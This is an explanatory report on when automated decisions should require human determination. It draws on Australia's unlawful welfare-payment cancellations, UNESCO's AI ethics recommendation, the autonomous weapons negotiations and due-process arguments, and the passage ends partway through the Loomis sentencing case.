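# When an AI decision should require a human: life-and-death cases or every decision with legal effects

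## Where the life-and-death threshold came from and what the terms mean

Governments and companies use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a welfare payment, a loan, a visa or a job interview. Laws and ethical codes differ on when a person must take part in such a decision. Some require it only in matters of life and death, while others require it wherever a decision changes someone's legal position or seriously affects their rights. The life-and-death wording comes from a text on AI ethics that the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. Human rights advocates had objected to it while it was still a draft.

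### A cancelled payment in Australia

Between April 2022 and July 2024, Australia's unemployment payment system automatically cancelled the income support of 964 people without anyone considering whether their circumstances justified it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman describes the case in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the report of an official investigation. Australian job seekers must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who repeatedly miss tasks without a valid reason lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and then have their payments cancelled. At that last step, an officer of Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, checked whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the officer found none and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment.

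Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an officer who found no excuse also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response. A person might, for instance, have missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The software was not changed, officers did not take the extra step, and the Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful.

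With each cancellation, the job seeker lost four weeks of income and had to apply again. A second investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counted 985 cancellations. First Nations people made up 46% of those who lost payments, but an average of 16% of the people using the employment program. By 1 December 2025, the government had repaid 604 people a total of about A$873,000, or about A$1,450 each.

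An officer examined every excuse, but nobody decided whether to cancel the payment, which was the decision that mattered. The change from "must" to "may" required discretion, and a program that cancelled every payment after a recorded failure had none. The change did not rule out automated decisions, since the same Act lets the head of the employment department arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

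The dispute continues. The employment department, DEWR, restarted two other penalties on 26 October 2026, including payment cancellations for people who fail to reconnect with their employment service within four weeks, and it expects to bring back the rest in early 2027. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) contains protests from five welfare and legal groups. One of them, Economic Justice Australia, wants humans to apply discretion to every decision about payments that people need to survive, with enough time to understand the person's situation.

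### Three questions and the terms for them

Arguments about such cases often mix three questions: which decisions need a human, whether the human is involved before or after the decision takes effect, and what the human has to do.

A rule's *trigger* is the condition that makes human involvement compulsory. "Legal effects" is a much wider trigger than "life and death", because a legal effect is any change in a person's legal rights or status, such as the loss of a benefit. Economic Justice Australia's demand uses a third trigger, decisions about payments that people live on. The width of a trigger doesn't determine how much human involvement the rule requires. For example, a rule could cover every parking fine but require only that a person answer complaints.

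*Prior review* means that a person examines the case before the decision takes effect, while *review on request* means that a person examines it afterwards, and only if the affected person asks. The timing can determine whether someone living on Australia's unemployment payment can pay the rent. That payment is usually about A$715 to A$837 a fortnight, below an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

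*Human determination* means that a person makes the final decision in each case, whatever a machine has recommended. *Human oversight* means that people monitor a system and can intervene in it or stop it, without necessarily deciding each case. Australia had oversight in this sense, since the head of the department halted all cancellations of this type in July 2024. This protected later job seekers but came too late for the 964. Australia did not have human determination of the cancellations, even though an officer handled every file.

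### How UNESCO's wording changed

The life-and-death threshold appears in paragraph 26 of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September. The paragraph, under the heading of proportionality, lists three tests for choosing an AI method, followed by the sentence "In scenarios that involve life and death decisions, final human determination should apply." Twenty-four independent experts, appointed by UNESCO's director-general in March 2020, wrote the text and revised it that summer after a consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments.

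No other sentence in the draft's principles required a person to make the final decision in an individual case. Paragraph 36, under "Human oversight and determination", dealt with responsibility. Humans would sometimes "have to rely" on AI for reasons of efficacy, but it remained up to them whether to cede control in limited contexts, and an AI system could never take over ultimate human accountability. An agency could meet these terms and still automate every benefit decision, as long as it answered for the results.

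UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the member states adopted on 23 November 2021, differs from the draft in three relevant places. Paragraph 26 now calls for final human determination where an impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse" as well as where life and death may be at stake. Paragraph 36 has a new last sentence: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." Paragraph 38 offered people only notice and an explanation in the draft. It now also gives them access to the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and freedoms, and lets them make submissions to a designated staff member who can review and correct the decision, which is review on request as defined above.

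The two paragraphs on life and death are slightly inconsistent. Paragraph 26 calls for a final human decision in these cases without mentioning exceptions, while "as a rule" in paragraph 36 leaves room for some. UNESCO gives no example of an exception there, though autonomous weapons are an obvious case where people might argue over one. Anyone who reads only paragraph 36 will think the requirement for a human decision covers fewer cases and is weaker than it is in the full text.

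The new trigger in paragraph 26 also differs in kind, because it depends on whether the harm can be undone, whatever the subject of the decision. A department can repay a cancelled benefit but cannot easily give back a lost tenancy. The paragraph includes no test of what counts as "difficult to reverse", so the trigger could be very wide or fairly narrow. It applies where decisions "are understood" to have such an impact, without specifying who must understand this, so in practice the organisation running the system would probably classify its own decisions first.

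UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) does not identify which countries wanted the wider trigger. The narrow sentence was still in the draft that governments took into their first negotiating session in late April 2021, which covered only a small part of the text. According to the report, delegates then spent 12 days and more than 40 hours on paragraphs 26 to 134, considered over 300 amendments, and approved the outcome in June. The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, names the countries behind many other disputes. Singapore worried about a clause on sharing code and datasets. Iran wanted states, as well as people, to be informed of algorithmic decisions. Japan did not want to rule out legal personality for AI. Geingos records no dispute over the changes to paragraphs 26 and 36.

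So the wider trigger came from the negotiations between states, but it is not known who proposed it. It is even less certain when the sentence in paragraph 36 was added. It could have come from the same negotiations, or from the written comments of 48 member states that UNESCO's staff worked into the draft in early 2021.

### Global Partners Digital's objections

In its reply to the first consultation, Global Partners Digital (GPD, 2020), an organisation that works on human rights in technology policy, asked that individuals be able to challenge decisions made by AI systems, including those affecting their legal rights. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published on 30 April, GPD quoted the life-and-death sentence from paragraph 26 and criticised its threshold as "a very narrow set of circumstances". It wanted final human determination to be "required (or available)"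 wherever AI systems make decisions with serious impacts on an individual's human rights, such as criminal sentencing. Where impacts are less serious and human determination may not be feasible, GPD asked for human rights oversight and accountability instead.

This was an accurate reading of the draft, but the bracketed wording is a problem. If human determination is *required* at sentencing, a judge passes the sentence. If it is merely *available*, software could pass the sentence and a judge would review it when the prisoner asked. GPD did not choose between these very different arrangements.

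GPD published a second post, *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), on 3 August 2021, after the negotiators had settled the text. It welcomed what it called a "less restrictive approach" and quoted the new sentence in paragraph 36, but found it too weak. GPD thought the text should make clear that "human determinations and oversight" are needed wherever AI decision-making "may potentially produce legal effects or have serious human rights implications".

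This goes further than the April post. It adds "legal effects", a phrase also found in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, to serious human rights impacts as a trigger, and it drops the words "or available". In April GPD wanted determination for serious cases and oversight for lesser ones, and now it wants both for all of them. Taken literally, the sentence would require a person to decide every automated parking fine. GPD may not have meant that, since this is one sentence in a blog post, but nothing in the sentence rules it out.

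The August objection also gives an incomplete account of UNESCO's text. GPD quoted paragraph 36 but left out the widened paragraph 26, which already went beyond life and death. It had apparently read paragraph 26, because the same post welcomes UNESCO's stand against social scoring and mass surveillance, which appears in the next sentence. GPD also did not mention the option of making submissions in paragraph 38, although this comes close to the right of challenge it had requested a year earlier. AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), from another advocacy group, was more favourable. It praised the rights the text assigns to people affected by AI systems, which the group found missing from the European Commission's draft AI Act.

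GPD's criticism still partly holds despite these omissions. Paragraph 26 requires no human for a decision that has legal effects but is easy to reverse. Paragraph 38 covers such decisions where they affect rights and freedoms, but the person who has just lost something must ask for the review. A right to ask for review is of little use to people who cannot find out how to use it, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the Australian agencies' information on how to seek one unclear and hard to access.

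The Australian cancellations come out differently under each wording:

| Text | Trigger | What a person must do, and when | The cancelled payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 2020 draft, paragraph 26 | Life and death | Make the final decision | Not covered, unless losing the income endangers life |
| UNESCO, 2021, paragraph 26 | Life and death, or an impact that is irreversible or difficult to reverse | Make the final decision | Arguable: money is repayable, a lost home much less so |
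| UNESCO, 2021, paragraph 38 | Decisions affecting rights and freedoms | Review and correct afterwards, if asked | Covered, but only on request |
| GPD, April 2021 | Serious impact on human rights | Make the final decision, or be available to make it | Covered, if the loss counts as serious |
| GPD, August 2021 | Legal effects or serious human rights implications | Decide and oversee | Covered |

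The table gives no time for the two versions of paragraph 26 because UNESCO specified none. "Final" could mean only that a human has the last word, even if it comes late. But a late human decision can't undo irreversible harm, so the 2021 wording makes sense only if it requires human determination before the decision takes effect.

None of UNESCO's wording is binding. The 2020 draft recommended that states apply its provisions, and the adopted text added "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO's rapporteur attributes the phrase to Russia and adds that several other states thought it did not need saying. GPD accepted that the text would have no legal force but still cared about the wording, because it expected governments without a treaty on AI to turn to UNESCO for guidance. The 964 Australians could not have enforced paragraphs 26 or 38 against the department, and the Ombudsman found their cancellations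 unlawful because of one word in a domestic statute.

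## The case for requiring a human only where life or an irreversible loss is at stake

People who favour a narrow requirement can still recognise that automated mistakes about benefits or loans do harm. They can accept software making those decisions as long as people can appeal, and insist on a human decision beforehand only where an appeal would come too late because someone could die or lose something they can't get back. UNESCO's adopted text takes roughly this approach.

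### Why the line might stop there

The best argument for this rule is that some mistakes cannot be corrected afterwards. An agency that wrongly cancels a payment can restore it and pay the arrears, as Australia's government did, though that is a poor remedy for somebody who went hungry in the meantime. After a fatal mistake, a review can assign blame and perhaps prevent the next death, but it does nothing for the person who died. Review before a decision takes effect is therefore worth more in these cases than anywhere else.

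Reviewers also have limited time. A reviewer with 40 files and an eight-hour day can spend 12 minutes on each. With 400 files, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve whatever the software recommends. A rule that covers every decision with legal effects pushes agencies towards these shorter reviews unless they hire many more staff. A narrow rule lets reviewers keep spending 12 minutes on each case where a mistake would be worst.

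Opponents of autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without human intervention after a person activates them, often appeal to dignity. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that handing life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of the users and the dignity of the people they attack. An ICRC expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that autonomous weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

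Somebody aims an artillery shell at a place and chooses the moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may not know who will die, or when. This weakens the objection that a shell doesn't recognise its victims either. A more serious objection is that the dignity argument applies to decisions other than killing. A prisoner whose sentence came from a risk score could also complain that the court saw only data. Dignity is therefore a good reason to require a human in the decision to kill, but it doesn't justify exempting other grave decisions from that requirement.

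The argument from responsibility has the same limitation. In a joint appeal in August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned of a world in which responsibility for errors and breaches of the rules "becomes harder to establish". A law can make a commander responsible without requiring them to approve each strike, but it is hard to blame someone fairly for a death they could not foresee. Requiring a human decision in each case solves this problem because whoever made the decision answers for it, but it would solve the problem equally well for a refused visa.

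Timing and scarce attention are therefore the main reasons for keeping the rule narrow. Its supporters can add that states are more likely to agree on a short, clear rule. In an earlier joint call from 2023, reported in UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, Guterres and Spoljaric said that clear red lines would "benefit all States", and they wanted a treaty by 2026. The ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), points to earlier successes such as the bans on anti-personnel landmines and blinding lasers. But those treaties prohibit objects, which inspectors can look for, and it is much harder to check whether an officer really exercised judgement before a strike.

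### What the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General want

The narrow rule has the widest support in the debate on autonomous weapons. Guterres has described these weapons as "morally repugnant" and "politically unacceptable", according to Jurist, and has called for a global ban. In the August appeal, he and Spoljaric drew the "moral red line" at "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects users can't adequately predict or explain. It would let other autonomous weapons, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, operate without a human deciding every strike. For these it wants limits on the targets, area and duration, no civilians nearby, and a human supervisor who can step in. In this report's terms, the ICRC asks for human determination when the target is a person and human oversight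 when it is a missile.

The ICRC's reasons for treating people differently are partly practical. A soldier can be wounded or surrender moments before a strike, and the laws of war then protect that soldier. Objects can change status too. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while, then returned to ordinary use before the weapon struck it. Objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships, don't change in this way, so the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to strike only those.

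Militaries mostly keep to such limits already. According to the ICRC's position paper, a human operator supervises almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, experts had confirmed no case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already had some use in conflict zones, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Both claims could be true, since such drones might have struck only vehicles or buildings.

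The ICRC's position paper does not cover software that recommends targets to a person who then approves them. A ban on machines that choose human targets would not apply to a system that proposes hundreds of names a day to a hurried officer, because the officer would, at least formally, make each decision.

### The wording in the US directive and the UN draft

US policy uses softer language. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The clause requires systems to make human judgement possible, but it does not require anyone to approve each target. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also requires people who authorise, direct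 or operate these systems to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, so it applies to more than life-and-death decisions. The human involvement it requires, however, is weaker than UNESCO's "final human determination". It excludes mines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons because their victims set them off.

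US senators have tried to put some of this into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. When the military uses AI to plan other attacks, the bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it doesn't define. The outright ban covers only the gravest decision, and the wording becomes flexible even for decisions that are slightly less grave.

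The draft that governments have discussed at the UN is similarly flexible. It comes from a group of governmental experts (GGE) working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which had the group's provisional consensus in December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that lethal autonomous weapons comply with international law. States "should" achieve this through measures such as limits on targets, duration and area, a human assessment of the legal obligations, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Human judgement is a means to lawful use here, so a state could argue that a machine that performs well needs less of it. Someone who objects to machine killing on grounds of dignity would reject that argument.

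The July 2026 draft no longer had the earlier version's restriction on the kinds of object that autonomous weapons may strike, and it still did not ban targeting people. The ICRC said that these gaps "significantly undermine" the text but still thought it good enough to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group in September, similarly urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and to leave the ban on targeting people for the negotiations.

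### The November 2026 review conference

Those negotiations have not begun. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, ending with a draft treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee then suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons.

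The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the governments gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, and put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law governs these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

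Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it. Three days later, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

This record weakens the claim that a narrow rule is easy to agree on. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for 12 years. The case for requiring a human is strongest on this subject, yet the wording that came closest to consensus is long and unclear. The consensus procedure explains part of the failure, and willing states might do better by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, but that treaty would probably lack the countries that build most of the weapons.

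### How leaders drew the line in late 2026

Public figures outside the weapons talks have drawn the boundary elsewhere. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). Decisions about freedom could include bail, parole and immigration detention, which go well beyond life and death. But oversight requires less than a human decision in each case, if he meant the word as strictly as this report does.

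On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham was worried about AI improving itself without human direction. That worry concerns control of the technology as a whole, which a government could keep while still letting software refuse every visa application.

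Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that he was answering a suggestion that he favoured surrendering human free will, which he called "absurd". His example fits badly with a life-and-death trigger, because a self-driving car makes decisions that can kill. His distinction depends on how much authority the machine has over people, whatever the stakes of a single decision. The Australian cancellations are hard to classify this way, because cancelling one payment looks like a task, but deciding when citizens lose their income is part of governing.

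### Machines that must act before a person can

People already trust some machines with lives. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and gives a shock when it detects a rhythm that would soon kill the patient, who may lose consciousness within seconds. Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when the driver has not reacted to an imminent collision. If the law required a person to make the final decision in every life-and-death case, both devices would be illegal, and people would die waiting for a human to respond. Neither device needs AI, but the problem would be the same if they used it.

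People decide in advance on the class of cases in which an implanted defibrillator will intervene. A cardiologist sets the heart rate that triggers it, and the patient agrees to the implant and can later ask to have the shocks switched off. Delegates at the UN have discussed the same idea for weapons. The chair of the expert group asked whether humans can exercise judgement and control "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to human control should not mean constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

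Without a limit on advance decisions, any agency could satisfy the rule by announcing that it had decided all its cases when it bought the software. The ICRC's position paper contains a useful limit, although the ICRC wrote it for commanders. Because the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target, the commander must assess beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only under strict constraints that keep the number of possible outcomes small.

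A defibrillator comes close to meeting that standard. It either gives a shock or doesn't, an unnecessary shock is painful but rarely fatal, and waiting for a doctor would usually be worse. The patient bears the risk, gets the benefit, and has consented. A ship's missile defence meets the first part of the standard, because its targets are few in kind and arrive within seconds. A weapon that seeks out people fails that part, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a person might turn out to be a civilian or be trying to surrender.

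The same test explains what went wrong in Australia. While cancellation was mandatory, Parliament had already decided the whole class of cases, and the software only carried out that decision. Once the law called for discretion, the right answer depended on circumstances that no one had listed in advance, so each case had to be decided individually.

### Deaths that look like paperwork

The narrow rule can also miss fatal decisions, because many of them do not look like decisions about life and death. Suppose an insurer's software refuses 10,000 scans in a year, and one in 2,000 of those patients, or five people, dies of a cancer that the scan would have caught in time. Each refusal carries only a small risk and looks like a dispute about money, so an official judging the files one at a time would not class any of them as a matter of life and death.

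Child protection is an even harder case. A system might score calls to a hotline and close the ones with low scores. If it wrongly closes a call about a child in danger, nobody has been refused anything. The child doesn't know about the decision and can't ask for a review, and the caller may assume that someone is looking into it. Human review before the call is closed would matter most here, but a rule that required it only for dramatic acts, such as a drone strike or switching off a ventilator, would not cover this case.

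Supporters of a narrow rule could reply that the trigger should be a foreseeable risk of death, whatever the decision is about. But then someone must choose a level of risk. A threshold of one in 2,000 would cover the scans and probably many decisions on housing, heating subsidies and disability support, while one in ten would cover almost nothing that an office does. A legislature can avoid the calculation by naming particular decisions, as some US states' insurance laws do when they require a clinician for refusals of care. This is clearer, but the list includes only decisions that somebody thought to add, often after a scandal.

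### What counts as irreversible

UNESCO's wider criterion, an impact that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", follows from the argument about timing. If a decision that could cause death requires a human beforehand because no appeal can undo it, so does a decision that could lead to an amputation, a deportation that ends in torture, or the adoption of a child whose parents should have kept her.

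"Irreversible" is ambiguous. If it describes the decision itself, almost nothing an agency does is irreversible, because the agency can revoke a deportation order or reinstate a benefit. But the consequences of almost any decision are irreversible to some degree, since no one can give back four weeks of worry or a month in a cell. On a middle reading, a loss is reversible if compensation would leave the person about as well off as before. The Australian repayments may have done that for a person with savings, but not for someone who had lost a home.

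A loss can also be irreversible without being serious. Someone who misses a concert because software wrongly blocked their ticket can't get that evening back, but few people would want an official to check every ticket. The rule therefore also needs to specify how serious a loss must be before a human is required, which UNESCO's sentence does not do. Canada's federal government grades automated systems by how serious, lasting and reversible their effects are.

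Sometimes either decision can cause an irreversible loss. A parole system may wrongly keep someone in prison for months that no court can give back, or wrongly release someone who then kills. Requiring a human only for refusals, or only for releases, would leave the other kind of error without human review.

A more workable test would compare how long a correction takes with how long the harm takes to become permanent. If an appeal takes eight weeks and a landlord can evict after four, a cancelled payment is irreversible for a tenant with no savings. If the agency can decide the appeal in three days, the cancellation is probably reversible. Agencies could measure both periods, and they would have a reason to speed up appeals, because fast appeals would free them from the duty to review cases beforehand.

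Even this test depends on facts about the person, such as savings, health or a relative with a spare room, which the software often doesn't have. Someone would have to look into the case to find out whether it needs a human. The practical solution is to classify whole types of decision and assume that the applicant has little to fall back on. On that assumption, cutting off someone's only income, refusing them housing or detaining them would require a human beforehand. The narrow rule would then cover much of what Global Partners Digital asked for, though it would still leave out parking fines.

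## The case for requiring a human whenever legal effects or serious rights are at stake

Most decisions that governments and companies automate do not put lives at risk, and an agency can usually correct a wrong one. Supporters of a broad rule still want a human involved whenever a decision changes someone's legal position or seriously affects their rights. Some of their arguments depend on machines making mistakes, while others would apply even to a machine that made none. Several support only a right to reach a human when something has gone wrong, though they sound like reasons for a human to decide every case.

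### A hearing and stated reasons

The US Constitution forbids governments from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts count some public benefits as property, including Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automated systems were taking such benefits away without the procedures the Constitution requires.

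Someone facing a loss of this kind has a right to know what the government intends and why, and to answer before an impartial decision-maker. Systems in California and Texas ended people's benefits with no warning. Colorado's system imposed unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients. It also had caseworkers record whether homeless applicants for food stamps were "beggars", which no state or federal policy called for. Some of these systems kept no record of the rules they applied, so a claimant who got a hearing might not know what to argue against.

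In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be offered a hearing before their payments stop. This protects people much better than a later appeal, because they keep their income while they argue their case. But recipients have to request the hearing, so someone who doesn't answer the notice can lose the benefit without anyone reviewing their case.

The court doesn't always require a full hearing before the government stops a benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability payments before holding one, and it told judges to weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how many errors the extra procedure would prevent, and what it would cost the government.

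Citron thinks this test goes wrong when judges apply it to software one case at a time. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to examine the software that decides benefits claims, has a one in four chance of finding a flaw, and would save each affected claimant $2,000 by finding it. In a single case the expected benefit is $500, so a court would refuse to make the government pay for the expert. If the flaw would affect 1,000 later claimants, the expected benefit is $500,000, more than 12 times the cost. The government would pay for the expert only once, and running the corrected software for each later claimant would cost almost nothing.

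This is a good argument for examining the software, but it doesn't show that a human should decide each case, since one thorough hearing could fix the program for everyone. Most of Citron's other remedies also concern the system as a whole, such as testing it before launch, publishing its source code and making it log every rule it applies. A 2025 post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by Reason, similarly argues that testing and error rates should be central to due process, because judges handle cases one at a time and rarely act like "systems administrators".

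Due process therefore supports notice, reasons and access to a human. If losing the money would leave people destitute, it supports access before the loss takes effect. It doesn't require an official to read the files of people who don't object.

### Facts that nobody coded

Citron's second argument comes closer to requiring a human in each case. Laws can be rules or standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, which somebody has to apply to the road and the weather. Software fixes the outcome for each set of facts in advance, so Citron argues that it can apply only rules, and that agencies should not automate a policy that lets people cite circumstances the programmers could not anticipate.

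Citron, citing Australian government guidance, wrote that the word "may" in a statute is an explicit sign that automation is inappropriate. Fourteen years later, Australia's Parliament added "may" to its law on payment cancellations, but the software continued to operate as before.

Relevant facts can also be lost before anyone makes a decision, because a form has no place for them. Suppose a job seeker missed an appointment because a neighbour had collapsed, and the form offers only "illness", "transport" and "other". She has to guess which category fits, and may choose one that doesn't count. Citron points out that such errors are almost impossible to correct on review, because there is no record of what the person tried to say.

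A human who reads only the form the program used gains no extra information about the case. The argument therefore supports having someone contact the person and ask what happened, before the decision takes effect if the harm would come quickly, or afterwards if the agency can still repair it. Where the law leaves no discretion, as when a pension starts at a fixed age, only facts like the date of birth matter, and the argument gives no reason for a human to decide.

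Citron was writing about programs that follow explicit instructions. Current language models can read a letter about a collapsed neighbour, ask a follow-up question and weigh the answer, so software is no longer limited to circumstances that someone listed beforehand. The remaining question is whom the law authorises to exercise discretion. When a legislature writes that a decision-maker "may" cancel a payment, it might mean that an official must think about the case, or that any process will do if it considers the circumstances properly. The legislature could settle which it means by writing a clearer statute, but improving the model can't resolve the ambiguity.

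### A new human right

Human rights treaties already promise a fair hearing before an independent tribunal and an effective remedy for violations. But Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University, thinks a right to a human decision is hard to connect to existing rights such as privacy and due process, and that recognising it would mean creating a "brand new" human right. In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), he also says he thinks this recognition is well on its way.

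A French law of 1978 first banned sole reliance on automated profiles in certain decisions about people's conduct. Versions of this rule later appeared in EU data protection law (now Article 22 of the GDPR), China's 2021 data protection law, and treaties of the Council of Europe and the African Union. Lawmakers have defended such rules by citing concerns about arbitrary power, discrimination, lack of accountability, and people's inability to take part in decisions about themselves. They have also appealed to dignity, arguing that an algorithm has no empathy and judges a person's "data shadow". Shany argues that these reasons are close enough to those behind due process, equality and dignity for a right to a human decision to fit among existing rights.

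Shany acknowledges that the texts differ on which decisions the right covers, how much human involvement it requires, and whether it is a ban, a right to opt out or a right of appeal. The Council of Europe's convention protects a person from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration", which is closer to a right to be heard than a right to a human decision. Agreement that some such right exists is therefore weak evidence that a human must decide every case.

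Shany holds that a human right must belong to everyone and that nobody can lose it through their status or conduct. A right to opt out meets this condition because everyone would always have it, including people who choose the faster automated answer. The right to a remedy also supports later review, since a remedy is due only after a wrong has occurred.

The argument from dignity best supports involving a human from the start. If it is degrading for a machine to judge someone by their data, a later review may correct the result but can't undo the insult. But the argument is hard to limit. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* suggests that some of the same foundations could support a general right to deal with people instead of algorithms. Few legislatures would accept that for parking fines, so anyone who relies on dignity needs to explain why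 some automated decisions are degrading and others are merely impersonal.

### Judges who could be judged

Arguments for requiring a human because machines make errors become weaker as machines improve. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expected this and argued from democratic equality for keeping human judges even if machines outperform them. Citizens govern themselves, so those who make decisions should be subject to such decisions in turn. A juror who convicts a defendant knows they could one day be a defendant too. An AI judge can't go to prison, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept "robo-judges" only when the legal system also has "robo-defendants".

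Unlike the argument from due process, this one supports having a human make the initial decision. A right of appeal to a human would not be enough, because anyone who did not appeal would still have been judged by a system that could never be in their position.

The argument works well for juries, its main example, but less well for much of what governments do. An officer who decides visa applications will never need a visa for their own country. A tenured civil servant may be very unlikely to claim unemployment benefit. These officials could change places with the applicant only in a loose sense, such as by imagining it. If imagining it is enough, the argument depends on how officials think rather than on their position. The argument is therefore a strong reason to require human jurors, a fairly strong one to require human judges, and a weak one to require human visa officers.

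Another reply, from Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, is that role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in some other way. If the purpose is to discourage careless or cruel punishment, for example, strict limits on sentences might do as much as a judge's fear of someday being a defendant. This reply succeeds only if equality between judge and judged has no value in itself, and the original argument is that it does.

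Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later added, in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. A program could reduce one sentence in twenty, but that would be a lottery rather than mercy. Even so, mercy doesn't require a human in every case, because nobody needs it when an application succeeds, and a pardon comes after the sentence. Mercy also requires an official with the power to be lenient, which Australia's officers lacked while the law used the word "must".

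### The risk score in Eric Loomis's sentence

Global Partners Digital gave criminal sentencing as its example of a decision that needs a human. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) shows how much can remain in dispute even when a human is involved.

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

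The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless called them factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools that suggested an "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

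Loomis argued that this violated due process. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how the software had weighed the facts. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

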